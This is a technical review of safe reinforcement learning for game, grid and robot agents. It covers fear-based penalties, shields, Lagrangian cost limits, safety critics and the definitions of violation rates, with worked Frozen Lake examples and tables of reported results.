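The results on three Atari games were less consistent. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe and plotted the rates without giving totals. In Asteroids, the agent with fear earned more reward and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In Seaquest, it earned more reward but lost lives at a similar rate. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with fear learned quickly.

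The fear model can't protect these agents from their first catastrophe, because the danger buffer is empty until it happens. Even after that, the model only changes values, so random exploration can still cause harm. Lipton and colleagues aimed to stop agents from repeating the same mistakes, and the results on the toy problems support that narrower aim.

### What fear can cost on Frozen Lake

A fear penalty could also stop the agent from doing its task. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on this loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, then

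η(policy learned with fear) ≥ η(best policy) − λε

Here η is the average reward per step. The bound is useful if the best policy rarely goes near danger, for example if a driver stays well away from a cliff.

On Frozen Lake, though, every route to the goal passes beside holes. From the start square, the agent can move only to squares 1 and 4, which both border a hole. On the standard ice without a time limit, the policy most likely to reach the goal takes about 49 steps per episode. The agent spends about 30 of them on squares beside a hole, so ε is about 0.62, even if the danger zone reaches only one square from each hole.

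The agent reaches the goal in 14/17 of episodes, so the average reward is about 0.017 per step. With λ = 0.5, the value used for the Atari games, the theorem allows a loss of 0.31 per step, about 18 times the average reward the agent could earn. The theorem guarantees a positive reward only if λ is below 0.027.

This weakness affects the method as well as the proof. Suppose the fear model scores every square beside a hole as 1 and every other square as 0. An agent that always chooses Up spends half its time on squares 1 and 3, so its average penalty is 0.25 per step. The policy most likely to reach the goal has an average penalty of 0.31 and receives a reward of only 0.017, so it does worse overall. The fear model also penalises squares 1 and 3 when the agent chooses Up there and can't fall, because its scores depend only on the state, not on the next action.

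Early mistakes can make this worse. An agent that moves at random on the standard lake falls on its second move in one out of eight episodes. If the fear radius is 2 or more, each of these falls adds the start square to the danger buffer. Those examples stay in the buffer even though a skilled agent may later be in little danger at the start square.

Lipton and colleagues prove a second theorem about errors in the fear model. If the discount factor is unchanged, the reward lost to these errors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. Both theorems concern reward, and neither bounds the number of catastrophes the agent has while it learns.

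### A separate memory for punishment

Research on the brain suggests another design. Psychologists distinguish instrumental learning, which links actions to their consequences, from Pavlovian learning, which links a cue to an automatic response such as pulling back. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in a reinforcement learning agent.

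The instrumental part is ordinary Q-learning with rewards and punishments together. The Pavlovian part learns only from punishment:

```
p = −min(R, 0)
Vp(s) ← Vp(s) + α [ p + γ Vp(s′) − Vp(s) ]
```

R is the reward, so p is zero unless R is negative. Vp(s) is the punishment the agent can expect from state s onwards. A later reward can't cancel out this punishment, whereas in a Q-table a large reward can outweigh the punishments along a route.

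The agent then calculates a preference for each action:

```
withdrawal actions:  (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω Vp(s)
all other actions:   (1 − ω) Q(s, a)
```

The agent chooses at random, but favours actions with higher preferences. The weight ω controls the influence of fear. Suppose going forward has a Q-value of 0.5, withdrawing has 0.3, and Vp is 0.6. With ω = 0.1, the preferences are 0.45 for going forward and 0.33 for withdrawing. With ω = 0.5, they are 0.25 and 0.45, so the agent is more likely to withdraw, although it may still go forward.

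A fixed weight raises a familiar problem, because too much fear can prevent the agent from finding the goal. Mahajan and colleagues therefore let the weight depend on how surprising recent outcomes have been:

```
Ω ← (1 − αΩ α) Ω + αΩ α |δ|
ω = min(κΩ, 1)
```

The surprise δ is the bracketed difference in the Q-learning update, and Ω is a running average of its size. The constant αΩ controls how quickly the average changes, and κ controls how strongly it affects the agent. Fear should then influence the agent more when outcomes are uncertain and less as they become predictable.

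### Did separate fear reduce harm during learning?

Mahajan and colleagues tested this on small grids where moves succeeded with probability 0.9 and slipped to each side with probability 0.05. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step onto a painful square gave a penalty of 0.1 without ending the episode. They added up the pain over 1,000 learning episodes and averaged ten runs, so this experiment measures harm during learning when actions can slip.

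On the main grid, a fixed weight of 0.5 reduced total pain but made the agent take more steps to reach the goal. With a weight of 0.9, the agent lost track of the goal and did badly on both pain and steps. With the flexible weight, the agent was almost as safe as with 0.5 and took far fewer steps.

The fear weight settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because slips kept producing surprises. The method can't separate surprises caused by chance from those caused by what the agent hasn't yet learned, so if slips were more frequent, fear could stay strong long after the agent has learned everything it can.

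On a second grid, a reward of 0.1 lay on one side, and a reward of 1 lay behind a painful patch, which carried a penalty of at least 0.5 to cross. Without fear, the agent reached both rewards about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear rose, the value of the larger reward spread less through the agent's estimates, and the agent could miss the better option. On a third grid with three routes, more fear made the agent safer up to a weight of 0.7. Above that, the agent could receive more pain because it wandered for longer and kept slipping onto painful squares.

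The agent also had help before the 1,000 episodes in which its pain was counted. Mahajan and colleagues found the withdrawal actions by training in the same environment with punishments only, as a stand-in for evolution. They also tuned αΩ and κ separately for each grid, and they claim only that suitable settings exist. The agent still had to learn the punishment values from painful experience. These values and the average surprise both started at zero, so fear did not influence the agent's first choice.

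Mahajan and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in people. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers saw jellyfish in four colours and had to touch them or pull back, and the wrong choice often led to an electric shock. For two of the colours, the chance of a shock in the first half was 50% whatever the volunteers did. In the second half, the right choice avoided the shock 80% of the time. The volunteers received an average of 89 shocks in 240 trials, while choosing at random would have led to about 120.

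A model with flexible fear fitted people's choices and reaction times better than one with fixed fear, but the direct measures of behaviour showed no statistically significant effect. In their published assessment, eLife's editors call the paper's conclusion "convincing" and raise no reservations, but the paper acknowledges that uncertainty only ever fell during the experiment. A stricter test would also need cues that became less predictable. The study supports flexible fear as a description of human choices, but provides little evidence about how many accidents a robot would have.

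### Fear without the agent's own accidents

A robot may not survive the accidents that would teach it fear, but it could learn from examples that someone else provides. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, compare this kind of learning to a parent warning a child about a hot stove. They gave a neural network 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching a fatal state and 38 of an agent moving elsewhere. During training, the agent loses reward whenever its last few views resemble the dangerous examples closely enough.

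They tested this in Sidewalk, a simulated 3D world where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. An episode lasts at most 150 steps, and a fatal mistake simply ends it without a penalty. They trained agents with PPO for 1,000 episodes and averaged five runs:

| Agent | Average episode length | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images (earlier method) | 61 | 0.000 |
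| Fear of sequences, low threshold | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, medium threshold | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold | 108 | 0.001 |

With a low or medium threshold, the agent survived longer than it did without fear, though Sanchez and colleagues report episode lengths, not the number of deaths. The agents hardly ever reached the goal, so surviving longer mostly meant taking longer to fail. An earlier method that started from a known optimal policy earned 0.769.

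The agent that feared single images did worse than the agent without fear, because its fear never fell quite to zero. It lost a little reward on every step, so it could do better by ending the episode early, and dying was the quickest way to do that. A fear penalty can therefore encourage the deaths it is meant to prevent. Sanchez and colleagues didn't test slippery movement, and their method changes only the reward, so nothing stops the agent from taking a fatal step.

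Two recent projects on vehicles combine fear with curiosity. In one, *"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2025) use estimates of danger to constrain the policy while still encouraging it to explore unknown areas. They also choose which past experiences to replay based on how threatening and unfamiliar they were. They report faster learning and higher success rates in simulations and on real vehicles, but these results concern performance more than the number of collisions during training.

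### Letting an expert take over

The other project relies less on the agent's willingness to avoid danger. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, present SAGE, which hands control to an expert when fear is too high. The expert can be a person, a rule-based controller or another trained policy. Several neural networks predict what will happen next, and fear is a weighted average:

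fear = w · (predicted chance of a safety violation) + (1 − w) · (uncertainty of the prediction)

Curiosity measures how far the last prediction was from what happened. High curiosity lowers the level of fear at which the expert takes over, rather than rewarding the agent for exploring. If this level ranges from 0.4 on unfamiliar roads to 0.8 on familiar ones, a fear of 0.7 brings in the expert only on less familiar roads. The expert keeps control for a short time to avoid rapid switching, and the agent learns from the expert's actions. Fear also lowers the value of dangerous actions through a penalty that adjusts to keep average fear near a target, as in methods with cost limits.

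In SAGE, high uncertainty can trigger a takeover before any accident happens. But SAGE measures uncertainty by averaging the spread that each network predicts. On an icy bend where a car can go two ways, this spread should stay large however much data the networks are trained on. How much the networks disagree with each other would be a better measure of what they haven't learned.

Hu and colleagues also choose a penalty large enough to make every unsafe journey worth less than every safe one. This works for comparing single journeys, but if the wheels can slip, one policy can lead to both kinds. A policy with a small chance of a crash can then still have a higher average return than a safe policy.

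They tested SAGE on driving scenarios from Waymo's recorded traffic. In the adversarial versions, other cars behaved more dangerously, for instance by cutting in. These are the collision rates on 100 test scenarios, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no special safety method | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| TD3, no special safety method | 20.6% | 46.6% |
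| FNI-RL, an earlier fear-based method | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

Hu and colleagues also switched SAGE to a new route during training, after 1,000 episodes. Its success rate fell less than those of ordinary SAC and FNI-RL, and it had fewer collisions. But the expert for the new route was a policy already trained there through ordinary reinforcement learning. SAGE avoided some accidents because another agent had practised on the route first, and the comparison excludes that agent's collisions.

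On a small real vehicle, SAGE succeeded in all 20 trials of each of four indoor tasks, while SAC succeeded in 11 to 13 trials per task. HG-DAgger, which learns from expert corrections without a fear signal, succeeded in 16 to 20, so the expert probably accounts for much of SAGE's advantage over SAC. None of the experiments varied the grip of the road or floor. Hu and colleagues say that damaged sensors or very unusual situations could make the fear signal wrong, and that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

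### Fear Field and a shield that is out of date

A shield can fail when the ground changes, because it still relies on the old model. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) widens the forbidden area until the model has adapted to the change. Its shield has the locations of the holes and uses a small neural network to predict the result of each action one step ahead.

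After each move, the program measures the distance between the predicted square and the actual one. If they differ, it forbids every square within that distance of a hole, an area called the fear field. The shield picks the action with the highest Q-value among those it predicts will avoid the holes and the fear field. Meanwhile, the program collects 1,000 steps of new data and retrains the model. It removes the field after 800 correct predictions in a row.

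The experiment used a 10 × 10 version of Frozen Lake with 16 holes, and had 50 runs of 700 episodes each. For the first 350 episodes, each action moved the robot one square. The ground then became "slippery", which here meant that every action moved the robot one extra square in the same direction, with no randomness. Later the ground returned to normal.

| Method | Unsafe states |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.77192% |
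| Q-learning with a shield | 0.0156% |
| Shield with Fear Field | 0.00179% |

Fear Field reduced unsafe states by a factor of about 8.7 compared with the shield alone, slightly less than the "one order of magnitude" in the abstract. The paper doesn't say what the percentages are shares of, but they are probably shares of steps. They can't be shares of episodes, because 40% of the Fear Field runs had at least one unsafe state. That means at least 20 of the 35,000 episodes, or 0.057%, were unsafe, which is more than the percentage reported for Fear Field.

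Fear Field reacts to any wrong prediction, so the robot doesn't have to fall first. But the first wrong prediction can be a fall, for example when the model predicts that the robot will stop just short of a hole and it slides one square further. Caution also slowed learning after the change. In 2 of the 50 runs, the robot never relearned the task when the ground returned to normal, because the model failed to update properly.

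Random slips would cause a bigger problem. On the standard small lake, suppose the robot tries to move right but slips and moves up instead. It lands √2 squares from the predicted square, so the program forbids every square within that distance of a hole, which on this map means every square, including the goal. Even if only 5% of moves slipped, the chance of 800 correct predictions in a row would be below one in a hundred million billion, so the field would practically never go away. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues leave random environments to future work.

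### Blocking an action after one mistake

An agent could also refuse to repeat any action that has once led to disaster. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes an agent that records each catastrophic state-action pair in a table and blocks it from then on. Several agents can share the table, so that each avoids mistakes the others have made. In a toy environment, the agent had fewer catastrophes and earned more reward than ordinary PPO and several safe reinforcement learning methods.

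Random exploration and forgetting can override a fear penalty, but not this block. But the block requires identifying which action was to blame. In Shperberg and colleagues' experiments, the environment supplied this information to the agent, and they note that random effects make the mistake harder to identify.

Frozen Lake happens to suit the method fairly well. If the program blocks the last action before each fall, the agent can fall at most 21 times outside square 6, because only 21 pairs of square and action there can lead straight into a hole. All the best actions on those squares remain available. On square 6, however, the program would eventually block all four actions and need a fallback, and the agent could keep falling there.

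A fear model could learn warning signs and apply them to new states, while a probabilistic shield could account for how likely each slip is. Comparing the two would be useful, but there seems to be no published test that trains both on the same slippery task and counts their unsafe events over the same number of steps. Fear Field comes closest, but its shield used a model without probabilities, and the ground had no random slips. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used random transitions but didn't include a fear model in its comparison.

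## What do cost limits, safety critics and restricted exploration add?

A fear penalty works only if it is the right size, which depends on how often actions slip. With a cost limit, the designer instead states how much harm is acceptable, and the training program adjusts the penalty until the agent stays within the limit.

### A limit and a price

A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, write the agent's problem as

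maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here V(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. The Lagrangian method puts a price λ, the multiplier, on cost. The agent maximises

V(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

and after each batch of episodes the program updates the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (C(π) − d) )

The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of breaking the constraint.

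Take the standard Frozen Lake without a time limit, where each fall costs 1 and d = 0.05. An agent that tries to cross reaches the goal in 14/17 of episodes and falls in 3/17, so crossing is worth 14/17 − 3λ/17. Staying in the top row is worth nothing, so the agent prefers to cross as long as λ is below 14/3, or about 4.67. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 20, and the agent always finds the best policy for the current price:

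| Episodes | λ | What the agent does | Average falls | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 0 | Crosses | 176 | 2.53 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.53 | Crosses | 176 | 5.06 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 5.06 | Stays in the top row | 0 | 4.06 |
| 3,001–4,000 | 4.06 | Crosses | 176 | 6.59 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 6.59 | Stays in the top row | 0 | 5.59 |
| 5,001–6,000 | 5.59 | Stays in the top row | 0 | 4.59 |
| 6,001–7,000 | 4.59 | Crosses | 176 | 7.12 |

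The limit allows 100 falls in the first 2,000 episodes, but the agent falls about 353 times. The penalty for falling can rise only after the agent has fallen more often than the limit allows, so the agent breaks the limit before it meets it. With η = 2, the agent would keep crossing for 19,000 episodes and fall about 3,350 times. With η = 200, it would stop crossing after the first 1,000 episodes but then stay in the top row for the next 3,000.

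In this example, the swings continue indefinitely. The best policy within the limit mixes crossing and staying, and reaches the goal in about 23% of episodes. But whatever the penalty, crossing or staying alone always scores at least as well as the mixture, so the agent never prefers it to both. In the long run, the agent crosses in 17 rounds out of 60, which brings its average to exactly 5%. A neural network changes its policy more gradually, so its swings are usually smoother, but the delay remains. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, with the penalty first too weak and then too strong. The cycle gets worse when a network learns a separate multiplier for each state, partly because the network can also penalise safe areas near hazards.

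Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering in 2020. The ordinary update reacts slowly because it adds up past excesses. Their PID version also responds to the size of the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that affect the cost, and it includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. These methods reduce the swings, but they can't prevent the first breach. Starting with a high Lagrange multiplier doesn't prevent it either, because the multiplier applies to a cost that the agent hasn't yet experienced.

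Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks the limit before each update. It uses recent data to estimate how a change in the policy would affect reward and cost, then looks for the best change that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. It considers only policies close to the current one, because the estimates are less reliable further away. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, explain that CPO also shortens an update that would change the policy too much. The estimates can still be wrong, and an untrained policy may exceed the limit from the start. On the slippery grids described earlier, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both earned much less than a shielded agent that knew the slip probabilities.

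### What an average allows

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost per episode is 25. One agent spends 25 steps in a hazard in every episode. Another has 39 episodes with no unsafe steps, then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a hazard. Both agents average 25 per episode, so both meet the limit.

A bound on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state would distinguish the two agents. The first enters one in every episode and the second in 2.5% of episodes, so only the second would meet a bound of 5%. But this bound doesn't account for what happens after an agent enters an unsafe state, so it would allow the second agent's rare disastrous episodes.

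The two kinds of limit are the same if costs are not discounted and an unsafe event has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, as on Frozen Lake. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall on step 50 counts as about 0.6, so a discounted limit of 0.05 would allow about 8% of episodes to end in a fall at that step.

Lin and colleagues object that cost limits average danger over a whole journey. A car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, since a collision takes only one step. This is a good objection to a cost limit of 25, but a weaker one to a limit on the probability of a crash. When the wheels can slip, a limit on that probability may be the best that any method can offer.

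### What the CRAX benchmark found

Tomilin and colleagues tested seven cost-aware methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks at three difficulty levels. The tasks included reaching goals among hazards and walking without exceeding a speed limit. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and most results are averages of ten runs. A final policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

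| Method | How it handles cost | Safe at the end, of 24 tasks | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price | 23 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a price with the PID update | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while over the limit | 17 | 8 |
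| FOCOPS | Restricts each change to the policy | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method, but it rarely achieved the highest reward. Counting safe tasks is a crude measure because these methods tend to settle close to the cost limit. FOCOPS failed the easiest goal-reaching task with a cost of 25.1, just over the limit, and this counts the same as PPO's cost of 1,153 on a walking task.

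The reward ranking also depends on tuning. In a block-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O earned rewards between 25 and 34. Changing one general PPO setting raised all three to about 81, more than FOCOPS earned.

Final costs don't show what happened on the way, so Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average overshoot during training:

overshoot = average over training of max( C − d, 0 ) / d

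An overshoot of 0 means that the measured cost never exceeded the limit, and an overshoot of 1 means that the average excess equaled the limit. Periods below the limit don't offset periods above it. The seven rounds on Frozen Lake above have an overshoot of about 1.4. Even in the long run, when the average number of falls equals the limit, the overshoot would be about 0.7.

They reported this measure for four methods at the easiest level. The clearest case is a humanoid robot with a speed limit:

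| Method | Final reward | Final cost | Over the limit during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPO-PID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four methods met the limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it while learning. P3O's overshoot was above 1, so its cost exceeded the limit by more than 25 per episode on average. Because an episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, the excess adds up to more than six million units of cost in each run. The fourth method, FOCOPS, stayed within the limit but barely learned to walk.

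PPO-PID, which was designed to reduce overshoot, had less of it than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit. P3O had the most overshoot on all but one task, but it learned fastest on average. In two navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the limit because, as Tomilin and colleagues explain, the agent first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe. In two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, but even ordinary PPO ended within it, so these tasks provide little evidence about the methods.

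Tomilin and colleagues also tried training an agent in stages on the hardest level of a robot-arm task, first without a limit and then with a safe method. Every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit. Learning from camera images also made the limit harder to meet.

None of the tasks makes actions slip at random. The overshoot therefore comes from learning, and slips could only add to the difficulty.

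### Critics that predict danger

A cost limit applies to the policy as a whole, while a safety critic is a neural network that estimates how likely a single action is to lead to an unsafe event. The critic learns this separately from the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes three methods from 2020 that use such a critic. In Recovery RL, by Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues, a second policy takes over when the estimated risk is too high and tries to bring the agent back to safety. SQRL, by Krishnan Srinivasan and colleagues, rejects actions that are too risky and also uses a Lagrangian penalty. Conservative Safety Critics, by Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues, draws new actions until the estimated risk of one is low enough, and makes cautious updates to the policy.

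Such a critic usually moves its estimate towards 1 if the step is unsafe, and otherwise towards

g × (estimate for the next state and action)

where g is a discount factor. The discount makes the critic short-sighted. When Thomas and colleagues tested Recovery RL and SQRL on a hopping robot, they used g = 0.6 and a risk threshold of 0.3. An action that causes a certain accident immediately then has a risk of 1. The risk is 0.6 one step earlier, 0.36 two steps earlier and about 0.22 three steps earlier, so the critic doesn't object until two steps before the accident. It would also accept an action with a 25% chance of causing an accident at once.

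An untrained safety critic can't predict which actions are dangerous, so Recovery RL and SQRL start with data collected in advance. The agent may therefore have fewer accidents during its own training, but the critic still needs examples of accidents to learn from.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Thomas and colleagues let some of the agent's accidents happen in a learned model rather than in the real environment. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't unsafe yet but no action can prevent an accident, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. A short prediction is enough to avoid such states, because the agent never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop.

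Their method, SMBPO, trains several neural networks to predict the next state. It starts from states the agent has visited and simulates ten steps from each. If a simulation reaches an unsafe state, the agent learns to expect a penalty of C on every later step, forever. In a deterministic world where every irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within H steps, the best policy always chooses safe actions if

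C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C has to exceed about 0.11. With H = 100, it has to exceed about 1.73, because the agent can collect more reward before the accident.

The proof for learned models assumes the agent judges each action by the worst of the models' predictions. In practice this made the agent too cautious, so Thomas and colleagues used the average prediction, which the proof doesn't cover. They tested their method, SMBPO, on four simulated walking and running robots, with five runs per method, and counted every violation during training. SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards than Recovery RL, SQRL and two other methods, with far fewer violations. It still had some violations, and it began by collecting data with a random policy.

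The method is harder to justify when actions can slip. Thomas and colleagues outline but don't test an extension in which an action counts as safe if its risk is below p. An action that isn't safe must lead to an unsafe state within H steps with probability at least q. Their argument that a large penalty separates the two kinds of action works only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they note that q can't exceed p, and γ^H is less than 1, so the condition can never hold. The difficulty arises because slips make safety a matter of degree. If p is 5%, an action with a risk of 4.9% counts as safe and one with a risk of 5.1% doesn't, but a penalty affects their values almost equally.

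### Handing over to a fixed safe policy

Recovery RL has to learn how to escape from danger. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) write the escape policy by hand, so the agent learns only when to use it.

Their agent first practised for 4,000 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid with a moving obstacle, where collisions did no harm. They labelled the states that came within two steps of a collision and trained a classifier to recognise them. The agent then learned new tasks on three 15 × 15 grids. Whenever the classifier predicted danger, the fixed policy took over and either waited or moved out of the obstacle's path. These are the shares of training episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs of 2,000 episodes:

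| Task | Q-learning | Q-learning with takeover | Sarsa | Sarsa with takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

On the first task, the takeover reduced Q-learning's collisions by about 450 per run. A collision rate of about 11% in the 4,000 practice episodes would have cancelled out this reduction if those collisions had mattered. The agent explored with probability 0.6 during practice, so the true rate may well have been higher. The method therefore makes most sense when practice is harmless, as in a simulator.

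The comparison also favours the takeover because only the safe policy could wait. Waiting works on these grids because the agent's own moves don't slip. Frozen Lake has no wait action.

### Learning only from safe behaviour

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that a safety critic has to be trained on unsafe transitions before it can detect them. They want the agent to visit no unsafe states during training. In their method, a behaviour policy that stays in safe states collects all the experience, and the agent learns a better policy from it. The behaviour policy needn't be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough for the agent to learn something new.

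Ordinary Q-learning has a problem with such data. Nothing bad ever happens, so the agent may overestimate actions it has never tried. Lim and colleagues therefore replace the maximum in the Q-learning target:

r + γ · T · ln( Σ b(a′) exp( Q(s′, a′) / T ) )

Here b(a′) is the behaviour policy's probability of choosing a′, with a small amount added so that it is never zero. The temperature T controls how strongly the target favours familiar actions. Suppose the behaviour policy almost always chooses an action worth 0.5, and an unfamiliar action with b = 0.01 appears to be worth 1. Ordinary Q-learning would value the next state at 1, while the new target with T = 0.1 would value it at about 0.59.

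Lim and colleagues tested this on the small Frozen Lake map, using a hand-made behaviour policy that never chose actions leading into holes. The agent learned a better policy than the one that collected the data, and it learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning did with the same behaviour policy.

The paper doesn't say whether the ice was slippery, but it almost certainly wasn't. With any slip probability above zero, no behaviour policy that can reach the goal is certain to avoid the holes. Every route passes through square 6, where any action can lead into a hole, or square 9, where even the safest action can slip towards square 6. The experiment therefore shows how to learn from safe data when safe behaviour is possible, which is a different problem from learning on slippery ice.

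They also tried learning the behaviour policy from a dataset that contained only safe episodes. With slips, this filtering would hide the danger. On square 4 of the standard lake, Down leads to square 8, back to square 4 or into a hole, each with probability 1/3. With the falls left out, Down appears to lead to square 8 half the time. The safe action, Left, leads there only a third of the time, so the dangerous action looks better. Down would appear less often in the filtered data, but the behaviour policy couldn't learn from that data that Down is dangerous.

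In Cart-Pole, Lim and colleagues counted an episode as unsafe if the pole tilted more than 9 degrees. Their agent had a lower unsafe rate than most other agents with similar returns, but with continuous actions and only a dataset to learn from, it became too cautious and performed poorly. They acknowledge that the method depends on a suitable behaviour policy.

### A risk-sensitive method on slippery grids

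The study by Lin and colleagues does include random slips. Their method, Q-SCC, learns two controllers at once. The regular controller chooses a direction and is trained to reach the goal quickly. The emergency controller chooses between a "Normal" and a "Shield" mode, and is trained to keep the agent among safe states for as long as possible, even if the regular controller makes the worst choice. For large n, the chance of remaining safe for n steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, and the emergency controller makes Λ as large as it can. This objective is called risk-sensitive because the chances of staying safe at each step multiply, so good steps can't make up for a fatal one.

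The main test was a 5 × 5 grid with three unsafe cells between the start and the goal:

| Where the agent tries to go | Normal | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen direction | 70% | 60% |
| To the left of it | 10% | 12% |
| To the right of it | 10% | 12% |
| Opposite direction | 5% | 6% |
| Stays in place | 5% | 10% |

Whenever a move would take the agent into an unsafe cell, the agent stays where it is in Shield mode and enters the cell in Normal mode.

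Lin and colleagues trained Q-SCC and two other methods, RCRL and RESPO, for 150,000 steps with 100 random seeds. They calculated the probability that each final policy would enter an unsafe cell within 60 moves, before reaching the goal. This probability was exactly zero for Q-SCC, which was also more likely than the other methods to reach the goal. RCRL and RESPO had high violation probabilities, though the paper shows these only in charts. A second test, on a simulated car with 169 safe states, showed the same pattern after 300,000 steps.

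Q-SCC only had to learn where to choose Shield mode, which can't enter an unsafe cell however badly the agent slips. It didn't have to learn a safe route across slippery ground. The rivals had the same two modes and the same safety information, so they could have learned this too, and their failure is some evidence for Q-SCC's objective. But one of them, RCRL, assumes a world without slips, which put it at a disadvantage. On Frozen Lake, no action is certain to be safe on square 6, so none of the three would have a mode like Shield to choose there.

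Lin and colleagues prove that Q-SCC's converged policy never enters an unsafe state if a perfectly safe emergency action always exists. They state that this guarantee doesn't cover exploration or policies after limited training. During training, the agent picks a mode at random with probability 0.1, so it uses Normal at least 5% of the time. This gives it a chance of just over 0.5% per move of slipping into a hazard when it is on the cell at either end of the row of hazards, which it has to pass on the way to the goal. The charts of learning progress don't include these accidents, because Lin and colleagues tested saved policies with exploration switched off.

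## What is counted as an unsafe event?

Papers can use "violation rate" to mean different things. In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), an episode counts as a violation if the agents break a safety constraint at any point. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, an episode counts only if its total cost exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and an agent spends 20 steps of every episode in a hazard, with each step adding 1 to the cost. Its violation rate is 100% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

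### Eight ways to measure the same run

A training run has T steps, divided into K episodes. The cost c is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 on any other step, C is the total cost of an episode, and d is the limit on C.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe entries | number of times c goes from 0 to 1 | How long each stay lasted |
| Share of episodes with an unsafe event | (episodes with C > 0) / K | Repeats and long stays within an episode |
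| Cost rate | (sum of c) / T | When the unsafe steps happened, and whether they came in a row |
| Cost per episode | (sum of C) / K | How much the cost varied between episodes |
| Size of breach | average of C − d over episodes with C > d | How many episodes broke the limit |
| Longest run | most consecutive steps with c = 1 | All the shorter runs |
| Safe goal count | number of episodes that reach the goal with C ≤ d | How bad the other episodes were |
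| Final failure probability | chance that the final policy enters an unsafe state, calculated from a model | Everything that happened during training |

### Where the cost rate comes from

The cost rate goes back to *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released on 21 November 2019. At the time, some researchers counted how often an agent entered an unsafe state during training, while others compared learning curves and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed dividing the total cost accumulated during training by the number of steps.

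They gave several reasons for using the cost rate. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step, and runs of different lengths are easier to compare. The rate also includes costs below the limit, which carry risk too but are left out of a measure of breaches. It is also easy to check against a limit, because multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 corresponds to a cost rate of 2.5%.

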